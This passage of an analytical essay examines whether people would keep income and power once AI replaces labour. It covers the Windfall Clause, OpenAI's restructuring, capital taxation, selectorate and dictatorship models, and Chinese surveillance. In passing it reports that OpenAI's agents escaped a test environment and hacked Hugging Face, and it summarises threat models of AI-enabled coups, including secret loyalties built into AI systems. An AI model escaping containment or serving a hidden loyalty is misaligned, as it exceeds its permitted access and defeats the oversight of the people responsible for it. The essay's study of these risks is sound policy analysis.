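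Still, bargaining power affected the terms. The £20 million went to the slave owners, while the people they had enslaved received no money and had to keep working for them for several more years as "apprentices". A large slave rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 had also shown that keeping slavery was dangerous, and the Parliament that passed the act was the first elected after the Reform Act of 1832. The planters mostly resisted to the end, and slaveholders in the American South went to war to keep slavery.

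Abolition therefore suggests that moral conviction can defeat a profitable interest when the people who hold it have power over those who profit. British voters and petitioners could put pressure on Parliament, and Parliament could overrule the planters. Once AI replaces human labour, the public might have no such power over those who control the AI, and any restraint would have to come from the controllers themselves.

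However, those who control powerful AI would have much less to give up than the planters, who stood to lose their livelihood. A controller might have to give up a millionth of his wealth, a far smaller share than the 2 per cent of national income that Britain spent. The slavery example shows how readily people excuse a cruelty that makes them rich, but it is weaker evidence that they would excuse one that saves them almost nothing.

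Other cases are harder to interpret. Rich countries support severely disabled people who will never repay the cost, but those people have relatives who work and vote. Rich countries also support pensioners, who can vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably all contributed to wider voting rights, especially for women, but they attribute the extension of the vote to poorer men mainly to the threat of revolution.

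### Power without work

Rich democracies may keep their institutions even if most of their citizens no longer work. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can protect people, as they did in Norway after it found oil, but doubt that many countries could build them in time. Trammell and Patel go further and argue that redistribution should become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let high earners keep much of their income to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, an incentive that full automation would make unnecessary. People also tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

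Trammell and Patel think the main obstacle is that owners can move their investments abroad. If investments return 5 per cent a year, an investor who reinvests only in a low-tax country needs around a decade to hold twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At a return of 100 per cent, this takes a year. Laine adds that only about 13 per cent of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Even if all these countries stayed democratic and taxed their AI firms heavily, most people would still depend on autocrats or foreigners.

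Kulveit and colleagues worry that democracy could also keep its form but lose much of its substance. Voters would still elect politicians, but the politicians would rely on AI systems to recommend which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain what existing law means. This is speculation, but it suggests that regular elections wouldn't prove that people had kept their influence.

Trammell and Patel also suggest that people could have power without working, because power can come from "being sufficient for destruction" as well as from "being necessary for production". AI may make it easier for ordinary people to cause great harm, for instance by engineering a virus. A disgruntled worker could then threaten to release one unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. They don't recommend this. They want society to find a milder way to give everyone enough power to demand a say, and they compare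 the task to going to the gym once jobs no longer keep people fit.

People can go to the gym without anyone's permission, but controllers would have strong reason to stop the public from acquiring the power to do damage, and good surveillance might let them succeed. Such a threat also wouldn't necessarily benefit everyone, because a person with a virus can bargain for himself alone, whereas strikers usually bargain for a whole workforce. And the more dangerous ordinary people became, the more controllers might prefer force to payment.

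### Whether owners still need customers

Some people expect owners to keep supporting everyone else out of self-interest, because businesses need customers. In one online exchange, a participant argued that without a mass of consumers, growth would quickly stagnate or depend on bubbles. A supermarket chain certainly does badly when its shoppers have no money.

But if the shoppers' money comes from the owners, the owners as a group gain nothing by getting it back. Suppose they hand out $100, people spend all of it in the owners' shops, and the goods cost $60 to make. The owners have recovered their $100 but used up $60 worth of materials and energy, just as if they had given the goods away. A single shopkeeper can still profit. If he contributes $10 of the $100 and makes all the sales, he is $30 better off, at the other owners' expense.

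*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models this conflict formally. In the model, people buy necessities first, then luxuries as their income allows. AI replaces skilled workers, though people can still sell unskilled labour. Makers of necessities keep all their customers without any redistribution, but makers of luxuries lose theirs unless a tax on profits pays for a basic income.

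The outcome depends on who sets the tax. A luxury producer with sole control of policy would choose a tax just high enough for people to afford his product, if the state could collect that much. If the owners compete to buy influence over a politician, the politician adopts the policy that maximises their combined profits, which is a basic income of zero.

The model's assumption that people still have some earnings is favorable to the argument. Suppose people earn $100 from unskilled work, goods sell for twice what they cost to make, and the government takes half of all profits to pay for a basic income. People then end up with about $133, because spending that amount produces $67 in profit and $33 in tax, which they receive as basic income. The spending, the profits and the basic income all depend on people's wages, so they fall to zero if those wages do.

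Saint-Paul leaves out what owners buy for themselves. *The benevolence of the butcher* describes the opposite case, in which 10,000 people own all the automated production and trade only with one another. One owner's robots might grow food while another's build houses or rockets. This economy does not need a mass market. More customers would help to spread fixed costs, such as the cost of designing a medicine, but only if they brought something the owners valued, which customers spending the owners' own gifts would not.

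The participant who defended consumers replied that such a small group would soon have all the comfort they could use, and nothing would then drive growth. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests other things they might want, such as colonies on Mars, excavations in the oceans or greater security for themselves. If owners did run out of things to want, growth might stop without making any of them worse off, so they would have no reason to pay other people to revive it.

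Owners might still want something only other people can provide. The same participant imagined rich rivals competing for followers by paying them a basic income in return for allegiance. People would then have something to sell again, and competition between owners might raise the price. But 10,000 owners who each wanted 100,000 followers would need only a billion people, and some owners might prefer to compel allegiance rather than pay for it.

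## The case for turning goodwill into binding claims while people still have leverage

The leading AI companies already promise to benefit everyone. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI "to benefit humanity", OpenAI's charter declares a primary duty to humanity, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to humanity's long-term benefit (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). None of these statements gives any particular person a right to anything.

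Some writers think promises to share AI's benefits may well be sincere, but that people should make them enforceable while they still can. AI companies currently need staff, customers, investors and permission from governments, so others can ask them for binding commitments. The companies also don't know which of them will get extremely rich, so promising to share a fortune costs them little. Neither condition is likely to last if AI replaces labour. A company that means well loses almost nothing by binding itself to do what it already intends, so a refusal would give the public some reason to doubt its intentions.

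### Promising before the money arrives

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. The donation is calculated in bands, like income tax, but the bands are based on the company's profits relative to world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in that band that the company donates |
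|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits.

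That would be about $49 a year for each of ten billion people, which wouldn't replace anyone's wage. The clause yields much more if one company takes over a large part of the economy. A company whose profits equalled half of world output would owe about 22 per cent of world output. If ten companies split those profits equally, together they would owe about 8 per cent, and a hundred companies would owe only 0.4 per cent. The clause therefore raises the most from a single dominant company, which gives that company a reason to split itself up on paper.

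Signing early is cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of such profits and discounted future payments by 10 per cent a year. They put the expected cost at about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. (Discounting over the 41 years from 2019 to 2060 actually gives about $980 million, but the argument survives.)

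The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to defend in court. American directors must act in their company's interests, but judges let them make donations that could plausibly help the company. Judges also assess a decision by what the directors could know at the time. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion, but the grant looked reasonable then because investors had valued the company at about $100 million earlier that year.

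By the same reasoning, a company that waits until it is sure of a windfall may no longer be legally able to promise to share it. If the chance of a windfall rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the expected cost of the promise rises at least fifty-fold, and shareholders would have much better grounds to object.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the money and who would monitor and enforce the commitment. They worry about creative accounting and accept that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that intentionally breaks its word. They also concede that a tax might be better overall. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and donations can go abroad more easily than tax revenue. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle way and notes the concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few laboratories monopolise the profits.

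### Making the public a shareholder

Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a compulsory levy to finance an "American Equity Fund". Each year, large companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in cash. The fund would distribute shares and cash to every adult citizen. Altman assumed that American companies and land, then worth about $50 trillion and $30 trillion, would double in value within a decade. The levy would then raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults, but he estimated $13,500 because the levy itself would lower the values.

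Congress would have to pass this plan, but the government could then collect from owners who had never promised anything. Paying in shares would also transfer ownership, since an investor who bought no more shares would have about half of his original stake after 27 years. Altman wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments by making such deals unenforceable. He also suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, mainly so that voters couldn't keep awarding themselves more money. The same amendment could set a minimum rate to protect voters from the owners.

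With a public wealth fund, the state would hold the shares and use the returns to pay for services or dividends, so people in financial trouble couldn't sell their portion. But the government would vote the shares and could spend the fund, so citizens' claim would be secure only if they could still remove the government. A government that depended on AI dividends would also have a reason to protect AI profits.

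OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5 per cent stake, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who monitor the company. At the value implied by its foundation's accounts for the end of 2025, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $27 billion, or about $80 per American. OpenAI hasn't clarified where the shares would come from. Issuing new shares would dilute every owner equally and reduce the foundation's stake from 26 per cent to about 25. If the foundation gave up its own shares instead, its stake would fall to 21 per cent and the private investors would lose nothing. The public would then receive shares that a charity already held on its behalf.

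### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel want the tax rate on capital to rise with wealth. A flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would be more efficient because it doesn't discourage saving. But if the largest fortunes earn the highest returns, a flat tax would slow the concentration of ownership without stopping it. They accept that their tax would slow growth, because growth in an automated economy comes from reinvested profits and taxing capital reduces reinvestment. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they didn't live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

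Capital would also be easier to move. A factory now needs skilled workers nearby, but a robot factory could operate in an empty desert, in international waters or in space. Trammell and Patel point out that other countries can now punish a tax haven without losing much, because its real economy is small. A haven that attracted enough self-multiplying capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and after that nobody could safely punish it. Governments would therefore have to agree on a tax before any haven grew very large. AI might help them monitor one another and make credible threats, but Trammell and Patel call this hope tenuous.

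Land can't move, so a tax on land and other natural resources avoids the problem. But the tax can't raise more than those resources earn, because nobody would own land that was taxed beyond its earnings, and natural resources earn at most about 5 per cent of world income. Trammell and Patel conclude that such a tax can't contain inequality.

Resource income might still be enough to keep people comfortable. If the economy grew twentyfold and the resource share stayed at 5 per cent, resource income would equal today's world output. A tax that captured nearly all of it could pay everyone today's average income without taxing robots. Governments would have to separate the value of land from the value of what people have built on it, which is difficult, and share the revenue across borders, which they have rarely done on any scale. But owners couldn't avoid the tax by moving their assets abroad,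 so it is a more dependable claim than a larger tax on capital that can move.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The *AI 2040* scenario ends with people holding claims to the resources of space, which they may trade for assets on Earth. Wealthy buyers end up controlling most of these claims. One reader, who wanted to prevent a permanent underclass even if everyone was rich, replied that this happens because people can sell their claims, and proposed that nobody be able to sell their share, borrow against it or lease it out for a thousand years. American law already stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits and most pension rights. In the 1990s, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and let them sell the vouchers. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

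A ban on sales would matter most in the early years, when people who had lost their wages would be under the greatest pressure to sell. But they couldn't buy food with a claim on a distant asteroid that they weren't allowed to sell, so the ban would protect them only if they also had an income. Nor would the ban give them the means to use what they own. Someone who owned an asteroid but no rockets would have to hire a company that had them, and if there were few such companies, they could charge nearly everything the asteroid was worth.

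The reader also proposed allocating resources in stages. People would divide up those within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell, another 1,000 light years deep, to a later contest or civic process. If matter were spread evenly through space, the first shell alone would contain seven times as much as the initial sphere, so nearly everything would remain open to later decisions. A supplement to *AI 2040* similarly suggests distributing a tenth now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium.

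Allocation in stages would let later generations correct mistakes, but it would also leave the decisions to whoever holds power later. People who expect to lose influence should therefore want as much as possible settled early, unless they expect institutions to improve enough to justify waiting. Another participant worried that people might clone themselves to collect extra shares in later rounds. The reader suggested counting all the clones as one person, but that would require someone with the authority to count them.

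### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once built a commitment similar to the Windfall Clause into its structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission, and to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both investigated. OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per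 cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. They all own ordinary shares, with no cap on what they can earn.

This exchange leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI becomes fairly valuable but worse off if it becomes enormously valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that investors' capped claims had added up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received only the value above $1 trillion. With 26 per cent of the company, it does better as long as the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. If the company reached $50 trillion, the nonprofit would have $13 trillion instead of $49 trillion.

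A warrant reduces this difference somewhat by giving the foundation additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls the amount "significant" but does not state it. Even so, the company gave up the cap, which was designed for a future in which AI makes its owners extraordinarily rich.

The restructuring was possible because the nonprofit's board, which held the claim on everyone's behalf, also governed the company that wanted to end that claim. The board approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI had adopted the cap on its own, so it could remove it as long as two state officials didn't object.

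Those officials did obtain some concessions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, in this case "all of humanity". As conditions for not objecting, she required that the foundation keep the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, and that those directors disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding about safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release.

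California's conditions are in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between its attorney general and OpenAI. The company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission and give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and neither party can end the agreement alone. But the foundation controls the company only while it keeps a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The attorney general has no explicit veto over a change of control, so he might have to go to court to stop one.

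Nearly all these conditions concern safety and control. Neither state required the foundation to give away a minimum amount, meet a deadline or benefit particular people. The foundation promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, but its chair didn't say over what period, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Someone who loses their job to AI has no more right to that money than to any other charity's.

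The OpenAI Foundation is now extremely rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which lists about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, though it had started with only $14 million. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain compares this with the foundation's stake, which by then was worth close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to pay out 5 per cent, or $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt from that rule. If returns on capital rise far above 5 per cent, as Trammell and Patel expect, even a foundation that paid out the required 5 per cent would keep getting richer.

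Critics disagree about whether the foundation really controls the company. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Since then the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no resistance. That is some evidence of real authority, but a delayed release costs investors much less than a decision to distribute the profits would. Most of the foundation's directors also still sit on the company's board; *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counts only two of the 11 who don't. The second of those two, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreement with California.

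In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued the foundation and the company. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which don't depend on any promise OpenAI made in 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

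California had financial reasons to leave OpenAI alone. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Drago and Laine would expect a government in that position to become protective of AI companies. The attorney general sued anyway, which suggests that financial dependence takes time to weaken enforcement, or that elected officials still have other concerns.

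### Whether law can bind those who control AI

Each of these mechanisms works only if somebody can make an unwilling controller pay. If the controllers also command the machines that guard the data centres and police the streets, they can ignore court rulings against them. The public's shares would then be worth only what the controllers chose to pay.

In one online exchange, a participant argued that states have always collected taxes by threatening force rather than by relying on the kindness of companies, and that in a democracy voters decide who runs the state. Owners depend on the law too, since a shareholder has no physical hold over a factory, only a title and the expectation that the police will enforce it. If AI made law worthless, owners' titles would be in as much danger as everyone else's benefits. The participant also thought that AI could strengthen formal rights, since machines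 can be built to follow the law more reliably than officials do, and doubted that a government would let a billionaire assemble thousands of automated tanks.

Others in the exchange replied that a robot army, unlike human accomplices, won't inform on its commander. One participant worried less about billionaires than about generals or a head of state inheriting an army that an earlier government had automated with little thought for safeguards. Another expected a slower decline, in which institutions survive out of habit until powerful people discover they can ignore them.

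The point about the owners' own titles is weaker than it looks, because a state can protect some people's property and not others'. American courts enforced settlers' titles to land that the government had taken from Native Americans. Owners who trade with one another have good reason to respect one another's claims, since each can withhold something, but that reason doesn't apply to the claims of someone who has nothing to withhold.

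However, people don't lose their rights just because they are economically useless. Someone would still have to break the law to deny them those rights, and how hard that is depends on who commands the machines. If the state controls the use of force and voters can still replace the government, the state can tax an AI company without relying on the company's goodwill, just as it taxes a supermarket. This is roughly the situation in the United States now. It could continue after people stop working, provided that no single person can order automated police and soldiers to act illegally and that courts or legislators can check which orders those machines will obey.

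The objection is right if one person or a small group can command the armed forces without anyone else's cooperation, or if the government depends on a company for military systems it can't inspect or replace. In either case, a constitutional right to a dividend would give little protection, and even the most carefully drafted Windfall Clause would give less.

Some claims would be harder to cancel than others. A payment that officials must approve every year can end if they do nothing. But a share already registered in a citizen's name continues until somebody openly takes it away, which gives other people a chance to resist while they still can. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote is worth more than a promise of money. Similarly, people with limited leverage might do best to use it first to secure rules about who can command automated forces, because every financial claim depends on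 those rules.

Votes do much less for people outside the United States. A Kenyan can't vote in an American election, and two officials chosen by the voters of Delaware and California represent her interest in OpenAI's foundation. The Windfall Clause could send her money, but she would probably have no way to sue if the payments stopped. Her own government might bargain on her behalf while it had minerals, markets or diplomatic support to offer. Otherwise she still depends on the goodwill of American voters.

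## Whether controllers would give, coerce or neglect

A controller whom no court or electorate can overrule still has to decide how to treat everyone else. He can provide for them. He can use coercive control, which means securing their obedience by surveillance, force or the threat of cutting them off. Or he can neglect them because they are neither useful nor dangerous to him.

Economists and political scientists have modeled how dictators choose whether to give to their subjects, coerce them or neglect them. Most assume that rulers feel no goodwill, so the models suggest what a purely self-interested controller would do and how much difference goodwill would have to make.

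### Buying loyalty and paying for force

The economist Ronald Wintrobe treats a dictator as producing power from loyalty and repression. Loyalty is support that people give willingly, and he buys it with jobs, favours and popular policies. Repression comes from police, prisons and censors. He gets the most power for his money when an extra dollar spent on loyalty adds as much power as an extra dollar spent on repression. If repression becomes cheaper and can substitute for loyalty, he buys more repression and less loyalty.

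In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), Wintrobe compared two extreme types of ruler. A "tinpot" wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office so that he can enjoy his palaces and Swiss bank accounts, while a "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as possible. According to a 1999 discussion of Wintrobe's later book in *The Independent Review*, a dictator in the general model wants some mixture of power and personal consumption.

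Prosperity has opposite effects on tinpot and totalitarian rulers. When the economy improves, people tend to think better of whoever is in charge. A tinpot then needs less repression to stay in office, so he reduces it. A totalitarian uses the extra loyalty to repress people more. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (2001), Wintrobe adds that tyrants react as totalitarians do, while "timocrats", who care about their subjects, react like tinpots. According to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's book, the Shah of Iran made the tinpot's classic mistake of relaxing repression as the economy got worse, when he needed more of it.

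An AI boom could therefore make some controllers gentler and others harsher. Even the gentler response depends on people crediting the ruler with the boom. If people lose their wages while output soars, their loyalty may fall, and a tinpot ruler would then become more repressive.

No ruler has yet been able to rely on force alone, because the police and soldiers who use it have to be loyal. Obedient machines would remove that limit. They might also ease what Wintrobe calls the dictator's dilemma, which the blog post *The economics of dictatorship* describes this way: the more power a dictator has, the more reason he has to be afraid. People who fear a ruler hide what they think of him, so he can't tell who is loyal and may overpay his supporters to be safe. Better surveillance would help him tell who is loyal, so he could pay them less.

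### How many supporters a ruler needs

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, which starts from the fact that a ruler needs only some people's loyalty. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the smallest group of them whose support keeps him in power. In a country that elects its president directly, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is about half of it. Under a military junta, both may be small groups of officers.

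The ruler divides his budget between public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods, which only his coalition receives. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, who could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs 10 supporters, he can give them $100 each, which they prefer to the public good. If he needs 100, he can give them only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when he needs 50 of them, and if he needs fewer, people outside the coalition get nothing.

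This result changes for some goods when they cost less to provide. If the same public good cost $10 instead of $1,000, even a ruler with a single supporter would do better to provide it, because the supporter would prefer a $20 benefit to a $10 payment. A controller might therefore clean the air or stop an epidemic for his own sake, and everyone else would benefit. But food, housing and most medical care are private goods, and giving them to outsiders does nothing for his supporters, however little it costs.

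A small coalition also lets the ruler keep more for himself. In a talk published as Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, Bueno de Mesquita explained that a ruler has to pay his supporters just enough that they wouldn't do better by defecting to a rival. The rival can promise them a lot, but once in power he may replace them with people he likes better. The chance that he keeps any one of them is *W*/*S*, the size of the winning coalition divided by the number of people it could be drawn from. When *W* is small and *S* is large, defecting is risky, so the ruler can pay his supporters less.

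A simplified version of the model shows the size of this effect. Suppose all rewards are private, and supporters value a dollar next year at a fraction *δ* of a dollar now. A rival offers them his whole first-year budget, and after that he pays his coalition what the present ruler pays. The ruler then has to give his supporters at least this share of his budget:

(1 − *δ*) ÷ (1 − *δW*/*S*)

If *δ* is 0.9, he must hand over 53 per cent when the coalition is nine-tenths of the selectorate, 18 per cent when it is half and 11 per cent when it is a tenth. If he needs no supporters, he doesn't have to pay anyone.

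People outside the coalition can still threaten to revolt. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add this threat to the theory. A ruler can provide more public goods, which gives people less reason to rebel, or restrict "coordination goods", such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which makes a rebellion less likely to succeed. Restricting these goods also damages the economy, because people who can't communicate or travel freely are less productive. A ruler who relies on taxes therefore loses revenue by repressing people, whereas one with income from oil or foreign aid loses little. A controller whose income came from machines would lose even less.

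Their data on national leaders fit this account reasonably well. Among leaders who depended on small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP was associated with roughly half the risk of losing office. Oil exports of similar size were associated with a fall of about 20 per cent in that risk, though neither oil nor aid had a clear effect when the model included both. Non-tax revenue made no detectable difference for leaders with large coalitions. These are correlations, and the measure of coalition size is crude because it just adds up four features of a country, such as whether it has competitive parties and whether the military rules it.

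### When provision and force are both cheap

AI would make it cheaper both to provide for people and to control them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it cuts the yearly cost of providing for one person from $10,000 to $100, and of policing that person from $500 to $1. A controller who would otherwise choose the cheapest way to keep people quiet will then provide for them only if he cares enough about them to spend the extra $99 a year on each person.

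| Illustrative case | Provision, per person a year | Policing, per person a year | What goodwill must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | $500 | $9,500 |
| After AI | $100 | $1 | $99 |
| After AI, if people pose no threat | $100 | Nothing | $100 |

The controller can now easily afford to provide for everyone. Providing for eight billion people rather than policing them would cost an extra $99 each, or about $790 billion a year, which is roughly 0.006 per cent of world output after 100-fold growth. Yet force is still cheaper, and the ratio has widened. Provision used to cost 20 times as much as policing and now costs 100 times as much.

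Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the controller's motive. A selfish controller who wants as much obedience as possible from a fixed security budget looks at the ratio, so the fall in costs can make him rely more on force, which is now a better buy. A slightly kind controller looks at the difference, which has shrunk from $9,500 to $99, so the same fall in costs can make him more willing to give.

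The first row of the table leaves out people's work. Suppose a healthy, educated and free person earns the controller $12,000 a year more than a repressed one. Provision then costs $10,000 but brings in $12,000 and saves $500 on policing, so even a selfish controller gains from it. Labour-replacing AI removes the $12,000, which matters far more to the selfish calculation than the change in policing costs.

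The example also assumes that hungry people are as easy to police as comfortable ones. They probably aren't, since someone with nothing to eat has little to lose by rioting. If policing a desperate person cost over $100 more than policing a comfortable one, even a selfish controller would provide for people. The difference could well be that large while people still do most of the policing, but cheap surveillance and automated forces would make that less likely.

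Once people pose no threat, a purely self-interested controller would neglect them, spending neither the $100 on giving nor the $1 on policing. This changes almost nothing for a kind controller, who now needs enough goodwill to give up $100 instead of $99.

People whom the controllers neglected could still grow food, build houses and trade with one another as they do now, provided they kept enough land, energy and tools. But the controllers might want that land, since land that feeds a village could also hold solar panels or data centres. They would then have to weigh the value of the land against the effort of removing the villagers. So neglect is tolerable only for people who own enough to live on and can keep it.

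### What facial recognition did in China

The best direct evidence that AI already helps governments control people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchasing records. It identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and 28,023 contracts they had signed with police and other public security agencies. It then compared purchases and unrest in each prefecture, a unit of local government, quarter by quarter.

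Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand. To check that unrest caused the increase, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because storms and heavy rain affect whether protests take place. Unrest they could attribute to local weather led to even larger increases in purchases.

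Showing that the technology worked is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much weather that favoured unrest increased it in places that had already bought different amounts of the technology. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had a clear effect.

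This is fairly good evidence that facial recognition suppressed unrest, but it isn't conclusive. Local governments didn't buy the technology at random, so places that bought more may have differed in ways the data don't capture. With two of the four sets of control variables, the reduction of a quarter also just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The results come from news coverage in a country that censors its press, although protests, demands and threats showed similar patterns even though some are more politically sensitive than others. Beraja and colleagues say they aren't claiming that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

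A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Two years after winning their first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, the companies that sold the technology had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Money spent on control thus helped to pay for better AI, some of which the companies exported.

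Facial recognition from the 2010s is primitive compared with current AI, and China's government still needed its people to work. A state that no longer needed its people's work would lose less by using such tools heavily. AI may also reduce a controller's need to provide for people in return for their support, because it could persuade them instead. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

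### Doing without human helpers

With fewer police recruits, there are fewer people who can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies this point to seizures of power. Reluctant soldiers and officials can refuse, delay or warn others, and many will join a coup only if they expect it to succeed. AI that could do their jobs would let a very small group take over without their cooperation.

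They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design weapons.

In selectorate theory's terms, AI reduces *W*, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. A general who needs 10,000 soldiers has to keep them fed, paid and reasonably content, and their families expect something too. A controller who needs only three engineers can make them extremely rich at almost no cost. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, some of them could still stop him, but labour-replacing AI would eventually do that work too.

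Requiring several people to approve any major use of automated force would keep *W* from falling to one. But requiring a dozen officials to agree wouldn't by itself help the public because, by the logic of the $1,000 example, a dozen people are few enough to buy with private rewards. The rule would give no one a reason to provide for a much larger group unless the officials had to answer to that group.

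### Provision as a means of control

Giving and coercion can be the same policy, because whoever supplies everything can cut anyone off. Suppose a controller gives everyone $100 worth of goods a year and stops supplying those who criticise him, which saves him $100 a year per critic. He may still need some surveillance to find his critics and to stop their neighbours from sharing food with them, but most people will obey without force.

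Rulers have long preferred help they can withdraw. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates on African governments that required farmers to sell their crops to a state board, usually for less than the world price. The governments then offered cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. A higher crop price would have benefited every farmer, but officials could choose who received the subsidies. The farmers might have been better off if the governments had neither taken the money nor handed some of it back, but the governments would have had less power over them.

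AI would make it much easier to choose who receives benefits. A government that monitors everyone can adjust each person's payments according to their behaviour, at little cost and without announcing a rule. A basic income that an official can stop for one individual works like a private good, even if everyone currently gets it.

This changes how to interpret the $99 in the example. A controller who only wanted quiet might choose policing at $1, but one who wanted active obedience might pay $100, because people's dependence on the payments would give him control that policing can't. Generous payments therefore aren't good evidence of goodwill unless people can criticise the controller and still receive them. A government can also buy support and forbid dissent at the same time, as Saudi Arabia's did in March 2011.

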